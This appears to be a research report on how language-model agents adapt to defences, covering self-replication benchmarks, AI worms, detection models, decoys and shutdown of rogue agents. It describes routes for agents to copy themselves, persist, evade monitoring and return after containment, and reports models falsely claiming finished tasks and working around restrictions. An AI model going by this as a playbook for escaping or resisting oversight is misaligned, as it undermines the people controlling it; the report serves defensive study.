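In a *moving-target defence*, defenders keep changing addresses, passwords or software so that what an intruder has learned goes out of date. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of this defence against a language model agent, so it is unknown how long an agent's earlier knowledge of a network would stay useful, or whether the agent could keep up with the changes.

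Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes to find a server again after its address changes. If addresses change every hour, the agent has 40 minutes of each hour to work on the server, but if they change every 15 minutes, it has none. An agent that writes a program that can find the server in one minute would have 14 minutes out of every 15. The defence then depends on whether the agent can automate its search, much as Astra wrote programs to handle the guards in an ARC-AGI-3 maze.

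Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing adaptation to new obstacles, because their defenders could change passwords and connection rules during an attack. But they could also take many other measures at the same time, so the results don't isolate the effect of these changes. Alias2-mini's failure in the company network suggests that changing passwords mattered there, but alias2-mini had also locked itself out.

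Ghifiardi measured how fast a defender can make an intruder's access useless. In a scripted check, an attacking program with a valid key logged in to a decoy. The service refused the program's next request for records within 303 milliseconds of the start of that login, while a legitimate program completed all 100 of its requests. In a separate run with several attacking agents, three took the canary key and lost access 39 to 59 seconds after receiving the key. All 58 of their later requests failed, and some agents were still trying the same key minutes later. These agents ran a small model, and the service had blocked the agents themselves, so a different key would not have helped.

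In CL-Bench's database migration, GPT-5.4's memory became useful again once it had fresh feedback. This is a rough guide to what a stronger agent might do in a network, but an intruder may get less feedback, and each wrong guess could expose it.

A proper test would run the same agent on a fixed network and on networks that change at several intervals, with the same budget and security settings. It would record how long the agent takes to recover after each change, and whether the tenth recovery is faster than the first. It would also count the failures that the changes cause for legitimate users, since those limit how often a defender can change the network.

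## Tests of self-replication

*Self-replication* means that an agent sets up working copies of itself on other computers. If an intruding agent has done this, shutting it out of one machine doesn't end the intrusion. Besides breaking in, an agent needs three things to replicate: a copy of its weights, a machine powerful enough to run them, and a way to keep that machine's owner from switching the copy off.

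An agent can fail at these steps for three reasons. It may lack information, such as which software a machine needs, which it may learn from a few failed attempts. It may lack a skill, in which case it needs better weights or a tool that does the work for it. Or it may lack a permission or resource, such as a decryption key or a graphics processor, which it cannot get by reasoning alone.

### RepliBench

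*RepliBench*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2025, gives the most detailed breakdown of the steps. It has four parts: obtaining money or computing power, obtaining a model's weights, replicating onto new computers, and staying there without coming back under human control. AISI divided these into 20 families of tasks. For example, the agent signs up for a cloud-computing account in one family, and in another it has to get weights out of a server with security measures of varying strength.

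The published scores use *pass@10*, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

An agent that succeeds 7% of the time has a pass@10 of 52%. The measure suits a task that an agent can repeat freely, but it overstates the chance of passing an identity check that locks the applicant out after one bad document.

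AISI tested seven models. The best model had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when only the hardest versions counted. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) identifies that model as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models did well on tasks with clearly laid-out steps, such as renting suitable computers or moving cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check, and they struggled to get past realistic protections on weights or to set up copies that would keep running.

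Models sometimes failed for reasons largely unrelated to ability. Some claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, while others refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or stopped early despite instructions not to.

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time on them, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. These figures can't be compared with the April ones because they use a different measure and a smaller set of tasks. As before, models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at replicating and persisting. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It does not appear to have released newer replication scores, although its Zero Energy results show how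 much better models have since become at breaking into networks.

### Whole attempts from start to finish

AISI tested the steps separately and did not claim that an agent able to do each one could do them all in sequence. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested a whole sequence in May 2026. An agent on one machine had to break into a second, copy a model and its harness there, and get the copy to answer a request. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack, gave that machine suitable graphics processors and one weakness that was easy to exploit, and added no defences.

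The table shows how many runs reached each stage. It leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Full control of target | Weights copied | Model started | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
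| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 (33%) |

GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 12 of 36 runs, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never did. GPT-5.4 refused the task in 46 of 82 runs and the largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124, but rewording the task could change whether a model refused.

The Claude models had more trouble with copying than with breaking in. Opus 4 took control of the target every time but produced only two working copies. The Qwen models used a second agent for the copying. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after that agent started to a full context window or a transfer that ran out of time, "rather than capability limits". If so, a better harness or a longer time limit would prevent those failures.

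The Claude results suggest that skill mattered too. All three versions worked in the same harness against the same target, but the number of runs that copied the weights rose from 8 to 32 to 35. Newer weights were enough to overcome whatever stopped Opus 4. Managing a slow transfer within a limited time and context also takes skill. The researchers' explanation also leaves out many failures. In 15 of the 30 runs where Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control, the second agent never started.

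The 81% success rate for Opus 4.6 also does not measure how often it copied itself. Companies keep the weights of the Claude and GPT models on their own servers, so these agents could not copy them and installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. An Opus agent that succeeded could pass its notes and tools to the new Qwen agent, but not its weights. Qwen agents completed the same task 19% of the time.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so access to them isn't an obstacle. In some runs, agents fetched the weights from a public website on their own initiative instead of copying them from the first machine.

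Given a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different weakness each time. A single chain is not enough to estimate a success rate. In the repeated experiments, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, but the researchers started each later step from a saved successful copy. If the steps are independent, the model would complete all three in a row without this help about once in a thousand tries.

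### Information that later copies can use

Smaller models store less knowledge in their weights, but context can provide some of what they lack. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, argue that this missing knowledge explains much of the smaller models' poor record in earlier tests. They built a *worm*, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, around an open-weight model that fits on one graphics processor. The harness supplied technical facts as the model needed them.

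The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses planted in them. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines (62%) per run and reached as many as seven generations. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended. This is clear evidence of in-context adaptation, because the model could not have learned about those weaknesses in training.

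Besides supplying facts the small model lacked, the harness divided the work into phases, combined the output of several specialised prompts at each decision, and stored discoveries in memory. It therefore probably made up for weak planning as well as missing facts.

In October, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which tested whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

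The same project measured what copies gain from their predecessors' notes. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that small models succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time in the first generation. When each generation left notes for the next, success rose to as much as 84%. The notes are a change to the agent's files that later copies inherit. Much of the difficulty was therefore probably a lack of information that one copy could discover and pass on, such as which fix works on which device. A comparison with later generations that received no notes would make this conclusion firmer.

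To test the full sequence, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. It reached seven in the other, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (2026), in *Claude团队又搞事*. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

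The small models seem to have lacked the skill to combine the steps. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and the model in Guan and colleagues' worm did combine them. However, the studies used different targets and harnesses, and unfamiliar devices may be harder targets than servers with standard graphics processors, so size alone may not explain why the small models failed.

Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, wrote on X that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed". Nolan reports that he pointed out that the researchers' software launched the programs, that the researchers instructed them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps. These objections seriously weaken any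 claim that the models could break into real devices. They matter less for the finding about notes, which concerns what happens after an agent has got in.

The test also falls short of showing a self-sustaining population because, according to 华尔街见闻, GLM-5.2 installed a separate model with 8 billion parameters. Zhou and Freeman found that a model of that size could not yet carry out the whole process, so the trial shows only that a large model can spread a small one.

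Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if the small models kept improving at their past rate. Copies could then inherit better weights as well as notes.

### What the agents lacked

The table sorts the main obstacles by what was missing. The evaluators explain only some of the failures, so the last column shows which classifications are inferences.

| Obstacle | What was missing | Basis |
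|---|---|---|
| Simple identity check | Skill at making images, or a tool for it | AISI's analysis |
| Strict identity check | Permission | Inference, not tested |
| Well-protected weights | Permission | Inference |
| Copying and starting a model | Context, time and skill | Palisade's analysis for context and time, inference for skill |
| Setting up unfamiliar devices | Mostly information | Inference from the effect of notes |
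| Linking the steps, small models | Skill, which a harness can partly replace | Inference from three studies |
| Finding enough suitable computers | Resource | Palisade's analysis |
| Keeping copies running | Skill, and permission once someone objects | Inference |

An identity check can change category as image tools improve or verification gets stricter. AISI asked models to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a made-up identity card, both of which had to fool a simple automated check. Many of the cards were crude drawings. AISI expected image generators released after its test to improve the results substantially, and an agent could use one as a tool without changing its own weights. But if a bank compares the document with an official register, the agent would need a real identity, and probably a human accomplice.

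More skilled agents are better at exploiting flaws in the protection of model weights, and some of AISI's tasks had weak protection. Skill doesn't help an agent read the weights if they are properly encrypted and it never has the key. This barrier protects only models whose developers keep the weights private.

Computing power is a less absolute limit. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable graphics processors. Guan and colleagues' worm reduced the need for such servers by letting copies on weaker machines run their reasoning on captured machines that had a graphics processor. Anthropic's researchers went further and split a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model across 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, according to 华尔街见闻, which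 is about 34,000 tokens a day for both reasoning and writing. A single run on one of AISI's cyber ranges could use 100 million. An agent that gets round a shortage of processors this way may be too slow to respond to a defender.

### When someone takes access away

Most of these tests end once a copy works, so they don't measure how long it could keep running. RepliBench used accounts from simulated companies where possible, so those accounts faced no later fraud reviews or failed payments. Palisade's targets had no intrusion detection. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, which was responsible but leaves open how long it would last once someone was looking for it.

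In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts expect detection to be a serious obstacle because moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. The largest Qwen model in Palisade's tests took up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues agree that such transfers are visible, but point out that they are routine at companies that run AI models. They also cite a 2024 median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for an agent to make a copy.

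Copies spread faster than defenders can remove them if each copy gets enough attempts to replicate. If a copy makes n attempts before someone shuts it down, and each succeeds with probability p, it leaves n × p new copies on average. The population shrinks if this number is below 1. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33%, each copy needs more than three attempts for the population to grow, which would take about one and a half to three hours. Defenders would stop the spread if they removed every copy within an hour, but if they took ten days, they would have to rely on the agent running out of suitable machines. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every target is as easy as Palisade's and that removing one copy doesn't affect the others.

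If many copies depend on the same stolen password, rented account or unpatched weakness, a defender can stop them all by revoking or repairing it. Patching a single weakness would do less against Guan and colleagues' worm, which looks for different weaknesses on each machine. But copies on the worm's weaker machines would lose their ability to reason if defenders cut off the machines with graphics processors.

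*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a risk report from February 2026, describes the closest thing to a test of removal. An agent manages a service while an automated process periodically shuts down parts of it to reclaim computing power, and the researchers watch whether the agent replicates itself in response. This adds a threat that RepliBench lacked, but a scheduled process is much more predictable than a security team that investigates the first copy, changes the passwords it used and searches for others.

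An agent also has to keep trying after it loses access. By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no model spontaneously attempt to replicate. More generally, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) found that when Claude took unintended actions, it mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

A test of revocation could begin where Palisade's test ended, when the first copy answers a request. Defenders would then delete that copy, replace the exposed passwords and fix the weakness that let it in. Half of the agents would keep their notes and half would start again without them. If the agents with notes recovered much more often, the revocation would have mainly removed information. If neither group recovered until the testers restored a valid password, and both then succeeded immediately, it would have removed a permission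 that the agents could not replace.

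## Which defensive changes exceed the range

An agent may learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, but practice won't make a revoked password work. Most defensive changes fall between these extremes. How well they keep stopping an agent depends on how many attempts it gets, what it learns from each failure, how much a failure sets it back, how much it can remember, and which skills it already has from training.

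### What separates success from failure

The table gives typical conditions in the seven bodies of evidence, though individual studies differ.

| Case | Attempts | Feedback | Cost of a failure | What the agent keeps | Prior skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar games | Up to five times the human number of actions per level | A new picture after every action | A lower score | Chosen notes or full reasoning | Strong reasoning, no knowledge of the rules |
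| Unfamiliar languages | Unlimited test runs, three submissions | Output and error messages | None for test runs | Files | Strong in Python, weak in the language |
| Learning from reward | Three to ten | One number | None | Past attempts | Varies by task |
| Repeated work | At least 32 per task | Tests passed, query results | None | Past attempts or notes | Moderate |
| Attacks on defences | 5 to 800 per case | The target's output, often with a score | None | Best attempts, strategy files | Strong in rewriting text |
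| Computer networks | One session, from an hour to several days | Command results, some of them false | Loss of access, if anyone is defending | The session's context and files | Strong in the newest models |
| Self-replication | One run, with retries inside it | Error messages | None in most tests | Context, sometimes inherited notes | Uneven across the steps |

Tests that change one condition while keeping the weights fixed give the best evidence of which conditions matter. In *ExplorationBench*, Claude Opus 5 averaged 73.5% with feedback, while no system exceeded 11% without it. Memory also mattered in ARC Prize's games, where GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% once it could build on its earlier reasoning. Extra attempts help mainly when the agent learns something from each one. In Befunge-98, eight independent attempts helped GPT-5.4 far less than being able to run code and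 keep files.

An agent's prior skill determines how much it gains from these conditions. The helper code that let Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve most of the Brainfuck problems made almost no difference for Haiku 4.5. Better conditions may therefore make a strong agent much more dangerous but a weak one only slightly more so.

Researchers have done the least testing on how agents adapt when failed attempts have consequences. Active defenders stopped Claude Opus 4.6 mostly by blocking connections before it got in, so that result is little evidence of what happens when each failure risks an alarm. Most of the high success rates come from tests in which agents could fail without consequence. An agent's range is probably narrower on a monitored system than in those tests, but nobody has measured by how much.

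Some of the findings conflict. Kwon and colleagues' models barely used the scores attached to their past attempts, but attackers in other studies improved with the help of scores, partly because their software selected their best attempts. The attackers also ran stronger models and usually saw the target's reply as well as the score. Agents in *CyberPersistBench* also coped much worse with strict controls than the Astra models did in Zero Energy, but the models, harnesses and budgets all differed.

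Notes also have mixed effects. They helped small models set up unfamiliar devices, but made GPT-4.1 worse on three of five websites. Notes seem to help most when they supply a fact that the agent lacks and that is still true, and they can hurt when the agent already knows enough or the fact has changed.

### Sorting the changes

Several groups have proposed defences against *rogue agents*, which operate outside anyone's control, or against agents that attack computer systems. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) concentrate on detection. They propose decoys designed for agents, AI that sorts security alerts, and a system for sharing alerts between organisations. They also want agents that deal with critical infrastructure to carry an identifier that others can verify cryptographically.

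Other proposals concentrate on cutting off the computers and networks that a rogue agent needs. Examples are Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). The essay *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, which builds on work at the research institute RAND, looks for safeguards based on limits to computation, information and physical action that even a superintelligent system could not overcome.

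The table lists these proposals alongside the experimental evidence. The confidence level applies to the judgement about what could get past a change, not to how much protection the change gives.

| Defensive change | What could get past it | Evidence | Confidence | Proposals of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered rules or interfaces with quick feedback | Context is usually enough for a strong model | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's hidden games | High if the new rules then stay fixed, medium if they keep changing | – |
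| Filters that an agent can probe repeatedly | Context is often enough, with a harness that keeps the best attempts | Nasr and colleagues' search got past four text filters in 71–94% of cases | High for published filters, medium for the newest models | – |
| Few or costly attempts | Context helps less, but copied tools and notes or new weights might raise the chance per attempt | Opus 4.6 took no flags when defenders covered every machine | Medium, because nobody has varied the cost of failure alone | Alert sorting, alert sharing and identifiers, from Mittelsteadt and colleagues |
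| Demands for a skill that the weights lack | Copied tools sometimes, otherwise new weights | Helper code took Sonnet 4.6 from 12 to 64 Brainfuck problems, but Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7 | Medium, because a better harness might have helped Haiku | – |
| Exploiting a fixed weakness in the model | Notes may cover a known trick, but a lasting repair needs new weights or a harness that limits actions | Search succeeded in 96% of cases against a model trained to resist injections | Medium for office assistants, low for intruders | Decoys for agents, from Mittelsteadt and colleagues |
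| Removing computing power, credentials or access to hosted weights | Not a matter of learning, though the agent may find a substitute | Ghifiardi's service refused a valid key once it had blocked the client using it | High that learning cannot restore the access, low that defenders can remove every substitute | Shutdown measures, from Gruetzemacher and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* |

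The row a defence belongs in can depend on how defenders use it. An agent identifier that only records who connected makes failures easier to detect. If a power company refuses all agents without a valid identifier, the identifier becomes a permission that an intruder has to steal or do without. A filter that allows unlimited tries is also much weaker than the same filter with a lockout after three.

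### Succeeding before someone notices

A simple model shows how much detection can matter. Suppose each attempt to enter a system succeeds with probability q. Defenders detect each failure with probability d, and lock the agent out when they do. Let P be the chance that the agent succeeds before they detect it. The agent either succeeds at once or fails unnoticed and starts again with the same chance, so

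P = q + (1 − q)(1 − d)P

Solving for P gives

P = q/(q + d − qd)

The table works this out for some invented values.

| Chance of success per attempt (q) | d = 0.01 | d = 0.20 | d = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84% | 21% | 10% |
| 0.20 | 96% | 56% | 33% |
| 0.50 | 99% | 83% | 67% |

An agent that fails 19 times out of 20 will probably still get in if defenders notice only one failure in a hundred, but probably not if they notice one in five. A lockout after three attempts works even without detection, because the same agent has only a 14% chance of succeeding within three attempts.

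Learning raises q as the attack goes on. If q starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.05 after each failure, the chance of success at d = 0.20 is about 45%, compared with 21% if q stays at 0.05. A successor that inherits useful notes might start with q at 0.20, which gives it a 56% chance even if it learns nothing more. Catching an agent therefore helps less if its notes survive and the weakness it found stays open.

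Assuming constant, independent chances is a simplification, and the real odds could be better or worse for the defender. An average success rate of 5% might mean that one agent in twenty has the right idea and succeeds at once, while the other nineteen repeat the same mistake until someone catches them. The chance of success is then 5% instead of 84%, however rarely defenders notice a failure. Copies with the same weights and notes may well share their mistakes. But separate runs of one model can also differ widely, as they did in *ExplorationBench*, so starting several copies can produce more variety than letting one copy keep trying. Defenders also need time to act on an alert, and an agent may succeed before they lock it out.

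Most real systems have several layers of defence. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) models attackers that learn to break one layer after another. A layer stays broken for the attacker that broke it until defenders detect the attack, remove the attacker and repair everything. In one example with 15 layers, each attempt on a layer has a 5% chance of breaking it, and defenders have a 5% chance of detecting each failure. Lohn calculates that 100,000 separate attackers would have less than a 5% chance of achieving even one breach.

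That figure is far too low, because the calculation assumes that every attacker fails 19 times at each layer, which is the average. Some attackers would be lucky and finish before anyone noticed them. Applying the formula for P to each layer gives a single attacker about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through, so at least one of 100,000 attackers would almost certainly succeed. Defenders would need 22 layers to bring the risk of a breach below 5%.

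Lohn's main conclusion still holds after the correction. Each extra layer roughly halves an attacker's chance of success, so a few more layers can offset many more attackers. Doubling the detection rate to 10% would reduce the risk of at least one breach from about 99% to about 1%. This supports Mittelsteadt and colleagues' claim that modest gains in detection can sharply reduce attackers' success.

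Lohn's model is less reassuring about copies of a single agent, which could share a file of notes. Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might overhear them. If copies did share notes, and defenders removed the copies they caught but repaired nothing, the group would fail about 285 times in total before breaking all 15 layers, but would lose only about 14 copies. Under these assumptions, repairing what a caught agent broke matters much more than deleting the agent. One repair can also stop other attackers that rely on the same password or flaw, an effect that Lohn's model leaves out.

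Capable agents may also be harder to detect. A conventional worm attacks the same way everywhere, so one patch or warning signature can stop every copy. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to vary their methods, imitate legitimate AI tools and divide an attack among several companies' models, so that no single company sees enough to recognise it. Sharing alerts between companies is meant to raise d when an attack is divided this way. Defenders can also gain time to respond to an alert by slowing the agent down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

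### Weaknesses in the weights

A defender who wants to exploit a weakness in particular weights first needs to know which model is attacking. *Say Shibboleth* describes how to use decoys to find out. One decoy, for example, releases credentials only after the agent has named its model and written a short record of the change it wants to make. Software then compares the record's wording with samples from known models. Combining the wording with the names agents gave identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time.

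Other decoys identify the harness. They might leave a request unanswered to measure how long the harness waits, or offer a password to test whether the harness masks part of it before the model reads it. These tests identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

The researchers also told six models to give a false name. This made the names unreliable, but the models' writing still helped to identify them. The instruction in the context changed what the agents disclosed without fully hiding habits that came from training. A harness that rewrote the agent's text before sending it might hide these habits, though the researchers did not report testing this.

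Defenders who know which model an agent runs on may still have no way to stop it. *Say Shibboleth* found that planted instructions were generally unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5, and that they also revealed to the agent that it was in a hostile environment. Defenders would need to find a weakness that the current model still has, and they would rarely get hundreds of tries against an intruder to do so. The table therefore gives low confidence for intruders, despite the very high success rates against office assistants.

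False feedback may be more dependable than planted instructions. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, a router sends every later request from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the application. Any attack that then succeeds affects only the copy, but the agent's notes record it as a success against the real application. The approach depends on confirming the attacker before it does damage and on recognising it if it returns from another address.

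An agent that recognises such a trap may still act on it. *A Gingerbread House* cites work by Prinos and colleagues (2026) in which agents kept acting on traps that they said they had recognised. But the agents in the AgentSnare tests noticed the fixed traps and soon moved on. The results may differ because of the models or because of how attractive the traps were. If agents sometimes act on traps they recognise, a copied warning would protect them less than their operators might expect.

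### Taking away what an agent needs

Some resource limits only delay an agent. Nasr and colleagues distinguish a defence that takes a few days of computing to break from one that is as hard to break as strong encryption. An attacker can break the first by renting a cluster of processors for a day, but nobody has enough computing power to guess a strong encryption key. Only the second kind of defence belongs in the bottom row of the table.

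An agent blocked by a technical safeguard may still find another route, such as persuading someone who holds the key. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* treats people as a possible way around technical safeguards. Gruetzemacher describes related RAND work that aims to leave a superintelligent agent mainly with methods that carry a significant risk of failure or detection, such as persuasion. Such a safeguard leaves an agent only a few risky attempts at an obstacle it might otherwise have solved quietly.

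Removal can be narrow or very broad. At the narrow end, Ghifiardi's service blocked one client for 15 minutes and left others alone, even when the blocked client forged the address in its request to pass as another. In real networks, several users may share one address, so the same block could shut out legitimate users. An agent that controls a second machine could also return from there. The experiment ran only 20 sessions for each kind of protection, so a protection with no thefts could still have a true theft rate as high as about 16%.

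Gruetzemacher's proposals range from isolating one system or data centre, through shutting down parts of the network, to cutting off electricity. The most extreme measures might stop any agent that needs electricity, but they could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so governments would have good reason not to use them until very late. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, which suggests that the decision itself could cause delay.

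Authorities would also have to find every copy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says shutdown is fairly straightforward if a rogue system runs only in data centres, but warns that tracking it down could be "effectively impossible". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that nobody has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere once a replicating population has spread across organisations.

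Copies that nobody finds might return later. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program to monitor the news. When the program detects that authorities are relaxing their emergency measures, it restarts the agent, which still has what it learned from its failed attempt. No one has demonstrated this, and a large model would run very slowly across such devices. But the scenario shows why Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an agent from eliminating it: containment removes a resource only for a while, and the agent needs no new skill if the resource comes back.

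Gruetzemacher also discusses two hypothetical defenses from a 2025 RAND paper by Vermeer. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for rogue agents and delete them, and "digital vermin" would spread through computers and use up the capacity that a rogue agent needs. Gruetzemacher thinks a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the agent it was hunting, which would create a second system that people might struggle to control.

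### New models and better harnesses

The most serious objection to this classification is that its limits may not last. The next release may have a skill that the current model lacks, and a better harness may fix a failure. The evidence strongly supports this objection. GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on ARC-AGI-3 and never completed Zero Energy, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did far better on both.

Harness improvements are even harder to dismiss because they don't require new weights. The harness that took Astra to 99.9% also made it faster. ARC Prize reports that runs took roughly a quarter of the time across the public and semi-private games, and that Astra used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved with both harnesses. An agent trying to finish before it is detected would benefit from both the speed and the higher success rate. Agents can also make such improvements themselves, as the coding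 agents in *Mendel Gödel Machine* did when they rewrote their own harness.

New weights are different because a developer makes the change and copies of the agent inherit it. When a company releases a better model, an agent already at large does not benefit until it obtains the new weights. How hard that is depends on who is helping it.

Air and colleagues distinguish agents that people deliberately set loose from agents that replicate on their own initiative. When a person runs the agent, they can install the latest model and copy over the old notes. Attackers take up new tools quickly. ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI attacks, came out in July 2026, and *A Gingerbread House* reports that criminals and spies were using it by late August. A defence that relies on the agent lacking a skill may last only until the next model release if the human operator has access to new models.

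An agent acting alone could download newer open-weight models, but these are some way behind the best commercial ones. The new model also might not continue the old one's work, even with all the old model's notes. In tests by Air and colleagues, the largest Qwen model refused to replicate more than half the time. The agent could instead try to steal a company's private weights, but it would have to get past some of the best protection it is likely to meet.

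The agent's third option is to train itself. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained only a small add-on to a 9-billion-parameter model, which takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. Even the best of these updates helped much less than memory did. In two further environments, each tested with one task order, combining memory and training again worked best. An agent with open weights and some spare processors could improve itself a little if it had tasks with reliable feedback to train on. The experiment gives no evidence that such an agent could match a developer's next model.

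The objection therefore applies to some defences more than others. Defences that depend on unfamiliar rules, filters or missing skills need new tests with each major model, using the best available harness. Defences that limit attempts need new estimates too, because better weights can raise q and may lower d by making the agent harder to notice. In the invented example, with d at 0.20, raising q from 0.05 to 0.50 increases the chance of success from 21% to 83%. Better detection could not bring it back to 21%, because the chance of success would still be 50% even if defenders detected every failure.

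An agent with better weights still cannot use a key it has never had or a processor that someone has switched off. But better weights may help it steal a key or persuade someone to turn the processor back on, so defenders still need to retest the ways it could get a key or a working processor.
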